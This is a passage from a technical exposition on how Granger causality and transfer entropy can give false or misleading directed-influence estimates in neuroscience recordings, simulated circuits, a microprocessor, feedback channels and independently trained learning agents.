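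An arrow from functional MRI is therefore poor evidence about which region drives which, unless there is further information about the delays. Researchers still use the method. *The research progress on effective connectivity in adolescent depression*, a 2025 review, describes it as making "no assumptions", but notes in the same passage that its assumptions of stationarity and linearity may fail and that regional differences in blood flow make the order of events uncertain.

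### Slow dynamics and explicit mechanisms

Electrical recordings are much faster, but Friston and colleagues found that the test can fail on them too. They simulated two brain areas, each with four interacting populations of cells, and connected the first area to the second but not the second to the first. They took 256 readings per second and used a model with 16 lags. They calculated the Granger measure directly from the equations, so none of the errors came from having too little data.

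With stable dynamics and little measurement noise, the measure was right. It showed an influence from the first area to the second, mainly in the fast gamma rhythms, and none in the other direction. When the researchers strengthened the forward connection, only the forward measure rose. When they added a backward connection, the backward measure detected it.

They then raised the gain, which is how sharply each population responds to its input, and a strong false arrow appeared from the second area to the first. Higher gain made disturbances die out more slowly. The model's sixteen lags covered only a sixteenth of a second, and at high gain a disturbance still had more than a third of its original size after that time, so the model left out much of the relevant past.

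Adding more lags may not help. Computing the coefficients requires inverting a matrix of covariances between past values, and slow dynamics make those values nearly redundant, which brings the matrix close to being impossible to invert. The condition number measures how close. For two successive values with correlation φ, the condition number is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 19 when φ is 0.9 and about 10,000 when φ is 0.9998. In the simulation, errors became marked once the condition number passed about 10,000.

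Slowness alone does not cause the failure. A signal changes slowly if each value is 0.9998 times the previous value, plus noise, yet a model with a single lag describes it completely. The simulated recordings also depended on unrecorded populations and on delays, and no finite number of lags captures that dependence exactly.

Friston and colleagues found that a nonparametric version of the measure avoided the false arrow. It works from the signals' spectra, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a number of lags, but its extra flexibility risks overfitting. Measurement noise was still a problem. As it increased, both versions underestimated the forward influence and indicated a backward one. Friston and colleagues add that this took more noise than electrical recordings usually contain.

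For noisy data they recommend *dynamic causal modelling*, which fits an explicit mechanism. It starts from two equations, one for the hidden neural activity x and one for the recorded signals y:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, \theta) + v, \qquad y = g(x, \theta) + w.$$

The parameters θ include the connection strengths, v is random input to the neurons, and w is measurement noise. A vector autoregression has a single noise term for each signal, so it cannot separate v from w. In dynamic causal modelling, the analyst proposes several candidate circuits, fits each to the data by Bayesian methods, and compares how well they explain the data after a penalty for complexity.

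Friston and colleagues fitted such a model to a noisy version of their simulation and calculated the Granger measure from the fitted connections. The result almost matched the true measure and showed no backward influence. But the test was easy, because the fitted model had the same form as the one that generated the data, and they fitted it to the exact expected spectra instead of estimates from a finite recording. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right model in real applications.

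Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, object that dynamic causal modelling is unsuitable for exploration because it can only choose among a few hypotheses, which need independent support. Seven regions have 42 possible arrows between them, and therefore more than four trillion possible circuits, which is too many to compare. Granger's test doesn't need a list of candidate circuits, which is an advantage for someone who doesn't yet have a hypothesis.

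A circuit's mechanism determines its Granger measure, but many different circuits give the same value, so the measure alone can't identify the mechanism. Friston and colleagues therefore treat dynamic causal modeling as a way to estimate the connections, and the Granger measure as a description of how much information passes along them.

### Bias from fitting two models

In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon criticized the measure in *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis from a neuroscience perspective*. They argued that the usual way of estimating it gives badly wrong values even for simple systems, and that the correct value is also misleading because it does not depend on how the receiving signal behaves.

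They supported the criticism of estimation with a simulation of three nodes that resonated at 40, 10 and 50 hertz. Node 1 drove node 2, which drove node 3. Three lags described the whole system exactly. The usual method fits the long and short regressions separately.

Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017) reran this simulation 100 times in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* and confirmed the problem. The estimates at each frequency were strongly biased with the correct three lags and varied widely from run to run with 20. Stokes's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, also reports false peaks and negative values, though the true measure is never negative.

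This happens because a system with few lags can need infinitely many once a signal is left out. In an earlier example, each value of X is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, X has variance 1, and Y is the previous value of X plus noise with variance 1. One lag of X predicts Y as well as possible, leaving an error variance of 1. Without X, every past value of Y adds a little information about X's current value. The short regression's error variance is 1.68 with one lag and 1.62 with two, and it reaches 1.6 only with infinitely many.

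Geweke's measure should therefore be ln 1.6, or 0.47, but a model with one lag gives 0.52. Adding lags reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier, because there are more coefficients to estimate.

State-space estimation avoids the choice by fitting only the full model and calculating from it how well Y's own past would predict Y. In the example, let P be the variance of the error in estimating the value of X that is about to reach Y, for someone who has seen only Y's past. The next reading of Y reduces this variance to P/(P + 1). X then moves on, which multiplies the variance by 0.8², or 0.64, and adds 0.36 of fresh noise. In a long record P settles at a constant value, so

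$$P = 0.64\,\frac{P}{P+1} + 0.36.$$

The solution is P = 0.6. Y's own noise adds 1, giving the exact error variance of 1.6 without a second regression. For larger systems, the same reasoning leads to a Riccati equation, a matrix equation that standard software can solve.

Faes and colleagues applied this method to the three-node system. The estimates closely followed the true values where a link existed and were negligible elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues simulated 10,000 recordings of 500 observations each and got the same result, with no negative values. They also varied the recording length and found that the single fit had much less bias and variance than the two separate fits, except in long recordings, where both methods did well.

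They considered the criticism out of date. Others had described the problem in 2006, and several solutions were in print before 2017. Victor Solo had published one in *State-Space Analysis of Granger-Geweke Causality Measures with Application to fMRI* (2016). Barnett and Seth's software, which had more than 3,500 downloads, had used a single fit since 2012, contrary to what Stokes and Purdon had written.

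Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, conceded that a single fit solves the problem and withdrew their statement about the software. They explained that they had first submitted their paper in October 2014 and had not kept up with the literature. Stokes's thesis had included its own solution. Stokes and Purdon maintained that the warning was still useful because many analysts continued to fit two models.

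That settled the argument about bias, but published results from the older method still need careful reading. The bias mainly distorts the estimated strength of a link and its pattern across frequencies. If X does not influence Y and the full model has enough lags, the short regression for Y is already correct, so the bias does not make the ordinary F test produce false arrows. Better estimation cannot remove the false arrows caused by measurement noise or slow sampling, because they appear even when the measure is computed exactly.

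### Independence from the receiver

In Stokes and Purdon's other simulation, a sender node drove a receiver node. The sender always resonated at 50 hertz, while the receiver resonated at 10, 30 or 50 hertz. The receiver's activity looked very different in the three cases, but the Granger measure at each frequency was the same in all three.

A small system shows why. Let X be white noise with variance 1, and let

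$$Y_t = a\,Y_{t-1} + 0.5\,X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where ε is independent noise with variance 1. The coefficient a controls how Y responds to its own past. Both regressions include Y's last value, so both remove the term with a completely. The short one leaves an error variance of 1.25 and the long one leaves 1, whatever a is.

| a | Geweke's measure | Variance of Y | Total later change in Y after a one-unit push to X |
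|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 6.58 | 5 |
| −0.9 | 0.22 | 6.58 | 0.26 |

When a is 0.9, Y drifts slowly and a push to X has a lasting effect. When a is −0.9, Y swings back and forth and most of the effect cancels out. The total effect is 19 times larger in the first case, but the Granger measure is the same in both.

Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious defect because neuroscientists usually want to explain something they have observed, such as a 10-hertz rhythm in one brain area. They cannot learn what produces that rhythm from a measure that stays the same whether the receiver oscillates at 10 hertz or 50.

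Faes and colleagues obtained the same result but thought it reasonable. They used a related quantity called directed coherence, which is the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the sender. This share can stay the same when the receiver's total power changes. Multiplying the share by the receiver's power gives the amount that the sender contributed, which does reflect the receiver's rhythm. In the table, the share is 20 percent in every row, but the variance in Y that comes from X is 0.25 in the first row and 1.32 in the others.

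Barnett and colleagues replied that the independence was already known and followed from the definition. In their view, Stokes and Purdon wanted a measure of mechanism, which neuroscientists call *effective connectivity*, and dynamic causal modelling is designed for that. Granger causality measures directed *functional connectivity*, the statistical dependence between recorded signals, and its size shows how much information flows from one signal to another. Barrett and Barnett had summarized this position in the title of a 2013 article, *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*.

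"Effect" is confusing here because the two groups use it differently. Barnett and his coauthors mean an effect size, the amount by which X's past reduces uncertainty about Y. Stokes and Purdon mean what happens in the receiving area, such as a rhythm that grows stronger. The Granger measure describes only the effect size.

Stokes and Purdon answered that the distinction between information flow and mechanism is clear in the abstract but might not hold in practice, because researchers need to interpret their results and tend to do so in terms of mechanism. They added that the measure depends on the chosen model, and that many papers do not report the fitted model. Barnett and colleagues replied in 2018 that Stokes and Purdon had misunderstood the model's purpose. A vector autoregression is a general-purpose tool for estimating information flow and is not intended to describe neural circuits,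 just as the regression line behind a correlation coefficient is not a theory of how two variables interact.

More simulations cannot resolve this disagreement, because both sides accept the mathematics and differ over what neuroscientists should measure. Barnett and colleagues are right that a measure of information flow does not have to describe the receiver, but people read the results as if it did, as Stokes and Purdon point out. The name encourages that reading, and even Faes and colleagues, who defend the method, call the word "causality" historically unfortunate. The two sides are closer in practice than the argument suggests, because publishing the fitted model and the receiver's spectrum alongside the Granger measure would address much of Stokes and Purdon's complaint.

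### When the measure changes but the connection does not

Researchers are most likely to misread the measure when they compare it between two conditions. *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information* (2020) used scalp recordings from 16 people receiving the anaesthetic propofol, and reported that information flow in the cortex fell abruptly when they stopped responding. Six of the recordings contained visible artifacts, but leaving them out did not change the shape of the curve. The paper notes that "Granger precedence" might be a more accurate term than causality. The fall in the measure does not establish that propofol weakens the connections between brain areas, because it can also fall when a connection stays intact and activity in the sending area varies less.

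Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026), in *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, showed this with simulated brain regions. They regarded the problem of bias as solved and asked how the measure relates to connection strength. In one experiment, they kept the connections between two regions constant and increased the outside input to one of them. With little input, that region was almost silent and the Granger measure from it was small. The measure rose as input increased, then fell abruptly to zero when the region became saturated, because a region stuck near its maximum barely varies. A software component whose output stays at its upper limit would also barely vary.

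They also varied the strength of one connection while holding the return connection fixed. Each simulated recording lasted ten seconds, with 100 readings per second. They computed the measure with two popular software packages, Brainstorm and Barnett and Seth's MVGC. A sixfold increase in the strength of the connection from a region with a fast gamma rhythm to one with a slow theta rhythm raised that connection's measure from about 0.2 to 2.0 in Brainstorm and from about 0.15 to 1 in MVGC. Strengthening the theta-to-gamma connection had only a small effect on its own measure. Above a certain strength, it also raised the measure for the gamma-to-theta connection, even though the strength of that connection had not changed.

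Inhibitory connections, through which one region suppresses activity in another, gave larger values than comparable excitatory ones. The measure has no sign, so it does not distinguish the two. Ranking connections by their Granger measure would therefore tend to put inhibition and fast rhythms near the top, even if all the connections were equally strong. Pelle and colleagues caution that these results depend on their model. They still think that changes in the measure often reflect changes in connection strength, but that its absolute value is a much less reliable indicator of strength.

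Both sides of the 2017 dispute agreed that other problems remained, including nonstationarity, nonlinearity and outside influences. In *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017) added noise, sampling rates and the pooling of signals over time and space. Researchers have made progress on some of these problems. For example, Parra and colleagues have a method for including recorded outside inputs. Using it in the propofol study would require measuring any effect the drug has on each region's activity separately from its effect on the connections between regions.

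## Tests on systems whose wiring is known

Simulations of two or three signals show how a false arrow can arise, but not how many arrows in a realistic graph are false. Measuring that requires a more complicated system whose connections are already known by other means. Since 2011, researchers have used the nerves of a crab's stomach, an old computer chip and simulated networks of hundreds of neurons.

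### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

A small circuit in the crab *Cancer borealis* produces the rhythm that filters food in its stomach. Three groups of neurons, called PD, LP and PY, fire in that order about once a second. Biologists worked out the synapses by recording inside neurons and deleting some of them. Five of the six possible directed connections between the groups exist, all inhibitory, and the missing one is from PY to PD.

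Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, analyzed recordings of 3 to 10 seconds from four crabs. They converted the spikes into smooth firing rates and ran the test using the previous 400 milliseconds of activity, about 40 percent of a cycle. In all four animals, the test produced a circle of arrows from PD to LP, from LP to PY and from PY back to PD. The first two arrows match real synapses, but the third is false. The test also missed the three real synapses that run against the firing order.

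Kispersky and colleagues attribute the false arrow to the rhythm's regularity. PD has its own pacemaker and always fires a predictable time after PY, so PY's activity helps predict PD's without causing it. When they simulated three irregularly firing neurons with the same wiring, the false arrow disappeared, and the test found every real connection except the one from PD to PY, which narrowly missed significance. They also simulated 84 rhythmic versions of the circuit with a wide range of synaptic strengths. The false arrow averaged 0.22 in the networks with a fully normal rhythm and 0.15 in the others.

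In the same 84 networks, the strength of a synapse explained at most 5 percent of the variation in its Granger measure. The 2017 dispute was about this gap between effect and mechanism, and in this circuit researchers knew the mechanism.

In *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, a commentary on the experiment, Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) argued more broadly that the method fails on robust circuits. A circuit that keeps working when parts of it fail does not depend on any single connection, so its output is weak evidence of which connections exist. They expected the problem to be worse in vertebrates, whose brains have many redundant neurons.

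The experiment supports this only in part. Kispersky and colleagues varied how regularly the neurons fired, not how well the circuit tolerated damage, so they showed directly only that strong rhythms produce false arrows. But their simulated circuits produced similar rhythms from very different synapses, and no analysis of the rhythm alone can recover a synaptic difference that the rhythm doesn't reflect.

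### A better model of the same circuit

Two years later, some of the same researchers got the right answer from recordings of this circuit in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity Alone* (Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues, 2013). Their new model predicted individual spikes instead of a smoothed rate. They also ranked connections by the estimated effect of a spike in one cell on another cell's firing over the next tenth of a second, instead of by the improvement in prediction. The nonexistent connection then came out weakest of the six in all four animals.

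Both changes were necessary. The nonexistent connection came out weakest in none of the four recordings when the researchers used the spike model with a Granger score, and in two when they used the linear model with the new ranking.

They also used each fitted model to generate new activity. The spike model kept up the crab's rhythm for at least 500 seconds in nine runs out of ten, but the linear model's output began to diverge after two seconds. This check is useful because it doesn't require knowing the wiring, and an analyst whose model cannot reproduce the data has little reason to trust the causal arrows inferred from it.

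However, all six possible connections were highly significant, including the one that doesn't exist. To turn the ranking into a graph, Gerhard and colleagues had to choose a cutoff using prior knowledge of roughly how many connections to expect. An analyst of an unfamiliar system wouldn't have that knowledge.

The experiment with picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibitory synapses, is stronger evidence because it compares the same circuit before and after an intervention. The five real connections weakened by 85 percent on average, and the change in the nonexistent connection was about a hundred times smaller in absolute terms.

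*Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time* (2021) reports that another prediction-based method, a version of transfer entropy computed from exact spike times, also finds the correct dependencies in a simulation of the circuit. So the 2011 failure came at least partly from smoothing the spikes and fitting a linear model, not only from comparing predictions.

### A chip that plays video games

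Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its 3,510 switching transistors, so a simulation could reproduce the state of every one. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulation, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten simulated seconds each. Nobody played them, so the recordings cover only the games starting up.

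Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of transistors around five sites in a microprocessor to imitate electrodes in a brain. Two sites were in the decoder, which turns each instruction into control signals. The other three were the status bits, the registers (small stores for data) and the accumulator, a special register that holds the results of arithmetic. They ran a conditional Granger test with 20 lags on 100 one-millisecond stretches from each game the chip ran.

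| Arrow | Result of the test | In the real chip |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status bits | Found | Real |
| Registers to accumulator | Found | Real |
| Decoder to registers | Found | Real, since the decoder's signals control the registers |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | Found in Donkey Kong | False, since the two parts work independently |
| Accumulator to registers | Missing in Pitfall | Real |

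Jonas and Kording conclude that the Granger causality graph gives limited insight into how the processor works. The graph also changed depending on which game the processor was running, although the wiring was identical.

Some of that change may be legitimate. A wire from the accumulator to the registers carries nothing while the program doesn't use it. If Pitfall rarely moved data along that route during startup, the missing arrow is correct for the recording, and the wiring diagram is the wrong standard. The false link inside the decoder is harder to justify. Both parts respond to the same instructions, which were not among the five signals, so the most likely explanation is a hidden common driver. The averaging probably contributed too, because a transistor between two sites counts toward both averages, much as electrical activity in the thorax entered every channel of the fly recordings.

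Jonas and Kording also tried interventions, disabling one transistor at a time. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and 186 others were each necessary for exactly one game. The transistors needed only for Donkey Kong perform general jobs such as addition, which the other games happened not to need, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". The interventions showed that a transistor mattered but not what it did, and the same caution applies to activation patching in language models.

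### When the past of Y already fixes its future

The chip is also a hard case because it is deterministic, meaning its complete state at one step determines the next. If Y's own past already predicts Y perfectly, as with Schreiber's alternating units, X cannot improve the prediction.

A counter with two bits shows how completely this can hide a connection. The low bit alternates, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the high bit flips after every step on which the low bit is 1:

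| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| High bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The low bit controls the high bit, and holding the low bit at 0 would freeze the high one. If an analyst uses one past value of each, transfer entropy from the low bit to the high bit is 1 bit, the maximum possible. The high bit is equally likely to flip or stay the same at each step, so its own previous value doesn't help predict it, but adding the low bit's previous value makes the prediction certain. With two past values of each, transfer entropy falls to zero, because the high bit is always the opposite of what it was two steps earlier and its own past predicts it perfectly.

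The linear test does even worse. With one lag, the low bit does not help a regression predict the high bit, because a flip raises the high bit as often as it lowers it. With two lags, the regressions with and without the low bit both have zero error, so Geweke's measure becomes log(0/0), which is undefined.

Kispersky and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem with the crab. A full cycle of an oscillating neuron's past activity predicts its next burst so well that no other neuron counts as a cause, even when the connection is real. They therefore kept the window at 40 percent of a cycle, but that choice probably helped create the false arrow. When PD is about to fire, its previous burst began too long ago to be in the window, so PY's recent burst stands in for the missing information.

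The analysis still produced arrows for the chip because its regressions could not predict each signal perfectly. They were linear, used only 20 lags and worked with averages over many transistors. The prediction errors came from these limitations, not from randomness in the chip, so a different number of lags or a different averaging radius could have changed the arrows.

Real randomness removes the difficulty. If a coin toss decides at each step whether the low bit changes, the high bit's past no longer predicts its future, and transfer entropy from the low bit to the high bit is 1 bit with any number of lags. Engineers can add such coin tosses to software, but that is a form of intervention. An AI agent that always chooses its most likely output in an environment that never varies is closer to the original deterministic counter.

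### Errors that more data cannot fix

Real neurons are noisy, so determinism is less of a concern in brains. In 2020 Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete described another problem in strongly recurrent networks, where activity circulates through many loops and most neurons are correlated. Attempts to infer connections in such networks typically find too many, according to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020). The cause is a mismatch between the statistical model and the process that generated the data. Hidden common drivers can't explain the error, because it occurs even when the recording includes every neuron. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) adds that the bias remains however much data is collected.

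Three signals are enough to show how a mismatch creates an arrow. At each step, C takes the value 0, 1 or 2 at random. Y's next value is 1 if C is 2 and 0 otherwise, plus noise with variance 0.05, so C affects Y only past a threshold. The third signal, A, depends on C but doesn't affect Y. It is 1 when C is 2 and 0 otherwise, with the value flipped a tenth of the time.

A linear regression of Y on C fits a straight line to a step-shaped response, which leaves an error variance of about 0.106. Adding A lowers this to 0.090, because A helps correct the line's errors. The conditional Granger measure from A to Y is therefore ln(0.106/0.090), or about 0.16, even though the analyst has recorded C perfectly and included it in both regressions. A longer recording makes the false arrow more significant. If the regression had a separate term for C being 2, adding A would not lower the error variance.

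The wrong model does harm here only if A and C are correlated, since an unrelated signal could not correct the line. In a strongly recurrent network nearly all signals are correlated, so many of them could have the same effect as A. Some mismatch is unavoidable because nobody has an exact model of real neurons.

As a remedy, Das and Fiete suggest suppressing the network with a simple input and recording it while it is far from its usual state. This presumably works because activity has had less time to circulate and correlate the neurons. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits are affected by systematic errors* (2020) quotes them as preferring this to applying sophisticated algorithms to data from a network in equilibrium. Their method requires an intervention, but a much cruder one than stimulating each neuron separately.

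### The same wiring under different conditions

In a larger network, the reliability of inferred connections depends heavily on the network's activity. Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, simulated cultures of 512 neurons arranged in 64 modules. They built networks with four average axon lengths, from 0.3 to 3 millimetres, so some had mostly local connections and others had many long ones. They then kept the wiring fixed while varying the background noise and the strength of the excitatory synapses, and simulated 200 seconds of activity for each combination.

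Their measure was a generalized form of transfer entropy designed for spike trains, not a linear Granger test. It gives every ordered pair of neurons a score, and they reported a connection when the score was more than one, two or three standard deviations above the average. They measured *precision*, the share of reported connections that are real, and *recall*, the share of real connections that the method finds. The table shows the best value of each across all combinations of noise and coupling.

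| Average axon length | Best precision, loosest threshold | Best precision, strictest threshold | Best recall, loosest threshold | Best recall, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 mm | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 mm | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 3 mm | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

About half of the reported connections did not exist, even at the strictest threshold and in the most favourable conditions. At the loosest threshold, more than three quarters did not exist. Precision and recall may peak under different conditions, so a single analysis might reach neither peak.

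These figures are still far better than guessing. In the networks with the shortest axons, only about 1 percent of pairs are connected, so random guesses would have a precision of about 0.01, and 0.43 is about 40 times higher. But when real connections are this rare, even a low false-positive rate can greatly reduce precision. The 512 neurons form 261,632 ordered pairs, of which about 2,600 are connected at that density. A test that found every real connection and wrongly reported 1 percent of the other pairs would add about 2,600 false arrows, for a precision of about one half.

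Precision was highest when noise and coupling were in balance. With strong coupling and little noise, the whole network fired in bursts, which made it hard to separate direct influence from indirect. When coupling was weak and noise was high, the neurons fired mostly at random, so one neuron's activity gave little information about another's. The reconstructions with the best combined score for precision and recall tended to come from the networks with the most varied activity, although this relationship was weak when axons were short.

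In networks with medium-length axons, strong coupling and low noise also made the inferred graph look more modular than the real wiring, while weak coupling and high noise made it look less modular. Someone who compared recordings from before and after a change in coupling and noise could conclude that the network had reorganized, even though no connection had been added or removed.

### Accurate reconstruction, and what it requires

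In the same month as those discouraging figures, another study recovered connections very accurately. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derived equations that link the connections in a large class of networks to the correlations between neurons. At high frequencies these reduce to

$$C_{ij} \approx V_{ij}\,C_{jj} + C_{ii}\,V_{ji}^{*}.$$

Here C_ij is the correlation between neurons i and j at a given frequency, C_ii and C_jj describe each neuron's own fluctuations, and V_ij is the effective connection from j to i. The asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses time. The formula contains only the two direct connections between i and j. We can tell them apart because a spike takes time to have its effect, so the influence of j on i appears at positive delays and the influence of i on j at negative delays.

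At high enough frequencies, only direct influences remain, because synapses and neurons smooth the signals that pass through them. In one common model, a single connection weakens a fast fluctuation in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 1.5. At ten times the frequency, a direct influence is about 32 times weaker, but one that passes through two connections is 1,000 times weaker.

This also deals with many hidden common drivers. A shared driver reaches the two neurons through two synapses, one onto each, so its contribution fades as quickly as that of a two-step path. The earlier proof that no method could detect a hidden driver still holds, because in that example Z reached X and Y without any smoothing. Wakhloo and Mizera add an assumption about how signals travel, which supplies the information missing from the recordings.

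They tested the method on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, using 5.6 hours of spikes from only 200 of them. The correlation between true and reconstructed strengths was 0.86 for excitatory synapses and 0.99 for inhibitory ones, which were four times as strong on average. The accuracy depends on several conditions:

- The network is stationary, and its neurons fire asynchronously, without collective bursts or waves.
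- Inputs from outside fluctuate independently from neuron to neuron, or are shared only through synapses that smooth them.
- The network is large, and its connections are mostly random apart from some simple structure.
- The recording is long and precise enough to measure correlations at high frequencies.

Wakhloo and Mizera note that the same network can meet the first condition with one set of inputs and violate it with another. They speculate that the method also works when collective activity is merely slow, but they have not yet shown this.

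Wakhloo and Mizera's results are compatible with those of Barjuan and colleagues. The 0.86 is a correlation between true and estimated strengths, while the 0.5 is the share of arrows that were correct, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. Wakhloo and Mizera also used a different method and about 100 times as much data, and they excluded the bursting networks that Barjuan and colleagues included. Nobody has run both methods on the same recordings, so it is unclear how much each of these contributes to the difference.

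For real brains, researchers have only a cruder map of the wiring to test against. *SPIDER* (Zhang and Takahashi, 2026) combined recordings from 43 sessions in 12 laboratories to estimate directed influence among 50 areas of the mouse brain, most of which nobody had recorded together. It used partial directed coherence, a measure related to conditional Granger causality but calculated separately at each frequency. The strongest links matched an anatomical atlas of the brain's pathways with a score of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means, roughly, that an anatomically connected pair would outrank an unconnected one nine times out of ten.

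This is encouraging for ranking links between whole areas, but such a score can look good even when many reported arrows are false, as the count of 261,632 pairs illustrates. The method also assumes that signals are stationary, and to fill in pairs that no session covered, it assumes that a few shared sources dominate the activity.

### An arrow against the flow of the message

An analyst who knows a system's wiring may still want to know which way information flows through it. When two brain areas are connected in both directions, the Granger measure is usually larger in one direction than the other. *Directions of information flow and Granger Causality* (2017) notes that many neuroscientists have taken the larger value to show the direction of information flow. Venkatesh and Grover (2015) showed in *Is the direction of greater Granger causal influence the same as the direction of information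 flow?* that the larger value can be in the direction opposite to the flow, even when measurement and estimation are perfect.

Their counterexample comes from an efficient 1960s scheme for communicating with feedback. A sender has to convey one number, θ, over a noisy channel. The receiver sends back its current estimate, and the sender then transmits only the remaining error.

Two rounds are enough to see the effect. Let θ have variance 1, let the forward channel add noise with variance 1, and let the feedback channel add noise R with variance 0.1. The sender first transmits X₁ = θ. The receiver gets Y₁, which is θ plus noise, and its best estimate is half of Y₁. The sender learns this estimate with a little noise and transmits the difference:

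$$X_2 = \theta - \tfrac{1}{2}Y_1 - R.$$

The receiver gets Y₂, which is X₂ plus fresh noise. Suppose the pair repeat this many times with a new θ each time, so that an analyst can estimate every variance.

Predicting X₂ from X₁ alone leaves an error variance of 0.35, because the noise the receiver got is unknown. Adding Y₁ reduces this to 0.1, the variance of the feedback noise. The Granger measure of the receiver's influence on the sender is the log of the ratio of these variances, ln 3.5, or about 1.25.

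In the forward direction, predicting Y₂ from Y₁ alone gives an error variance of 1.6. Adding X₁ reduces it to 1.1, so the measure is ln(1.6/1.1), or 0.37. The measured influence from receiver to sender is more than three times as large as that from sender to receiver, although the only purpose of the exchange is to get θ to the receiver.

The result depends on the noise. If the feedback noise had variance 1, like the forward noise, both measures would be 0.22, and with noisier feedback the forward measure would be larger. So in this example the comparison identifies the less noisy channel, regardless of which way the message is going. The same could easily happen with two AI agents, for example if one sends vague instructions and the other returns precise status reports.

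The backward arrow reflects a real influence, since changing the feedback would change what the sender transmits next. The mistake is to infer the message's route from the larger measure. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, say this mistake arises because Granger causality and related measures do not specify what the influence is about. They propose choosing a message first, then measuring which transmissions carry information about it, taking other transmissions into account. Their definition guarantees an unbroken path from where the message enters a system to any output that depends on it, but using it requires knowing the message and observing the transmissions.

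In the two-round example, an experimenter who knows θ can determine the direction more simply, because the sender knows θ from the start, while the receiver learns it gradually. The variance of the receiver's error falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first transmission and to about 0.34 after the second.

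## Influence reported between learning agents that never met

An agent that learns by trial and error usually explores a lot at first and less as training goes on, so its behavior drifts. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) measured how this drift affects a test for influence based on transfer entropy. The agents were trained in separate runs, with no shared environment and no communication. When the record covered all of training, the test still reported influence between practically every pair.

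### Two games and 2,000 null pairs

In the first game, the Public Goods Game, each player decides every round whether to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. The second, a congestion game, is a race along a corridor in which the payoff depends on how many agents arrive together. The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation. At every step an agent chooses between two actions, picking one at random with probability ε and otherwise picking the one with the higher estimate. The probability ε starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.05 percent per round until it reaches its minimum of 0.02 at round 7,823. Each run lasts 12,000 rounds.

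For each of 100 random seeds, Papadopoulos and Psannis trained six independent runs of a game and tested 20 of the 30 ordered pairs of runs, giving 2,000 null pairs per game. Nothing in one run can affect another, so any arrow between runs is false.

The test computes the transfer entropy from one agent's actions to the other's, using only each agent's previous action as history. It then recomputes the value 200 times, each time with the source's actions shuffled into a new random order. A pair counts as linked if at most nine of the 200 shuffled values match or exceed the real one. If shuffling were a fair comparison, about 5 percent of null pairs would count as linked.

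On the full record, the test gave false positives for all 2,000 pairs from the Public Goods Game and 1,999 of 2,000 from the congestion game. Papadopoulos and Psannis then dropped the first 8,000 rounds, which contain the *training transient*, the period when ε is still falling. The false-positive rates fell to 3.05 and 11.8 percent, respectively.

Dropping two thirds of the data makes the test less sensitive, so part of that fall could have come from the shorter record. The paper checked this by comparing early, middle and late windows of equal length. The rates of reported influence were 99.5, 6.6 and 3.05 percent in the Public Goods Game and 99.0, 8.1 and 11.8 percent in the congestion game. Early training is therefore the main problem, but something else keeps the rate in the congestion game too high later on.

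### Why shuffling makes drifting agents look connected

As a smaller example, suppose agents A and B never interact, and each cooperates with probability 0.5 in the first half of a run and 0.1 in the second. As with the unconnected signals that changed level together, A's actions help predict B's because they indicate which half of the run it is. Over the whole run, B cooperates after 43 percent of the rounds in which A cooperated and after 24 percent of the others. The transfer entropy from A to B, conditioned on B's own last action, is still about 0.02 bits.

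Shuffling A's actions spreads its cooperation evenly across the run. A still cooperates 30 percent of the time overall, but its actions no longer contain any information about how far the run has progressed. B drifts as before. Over 12,000 rounds, only about one shuffled copy in twenty would reach 0.0004 bits. The value for the unshuffled actions is about 50 times larger, although neither agent affects the other.

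To confirm that drift was responsible, Papadopoulos and Psannis changed only the exploration schedule. Holding ε at its floor from the first round cut the false-positive rate in the Public Goods Game from 100 to 23.5 percent. Staggering the schedules, or giving each agent its own rate of decay, left it at 100 percent. So an engineer can't avoid the problem by desynchronizing the agents, because it is enough that both change during the record.

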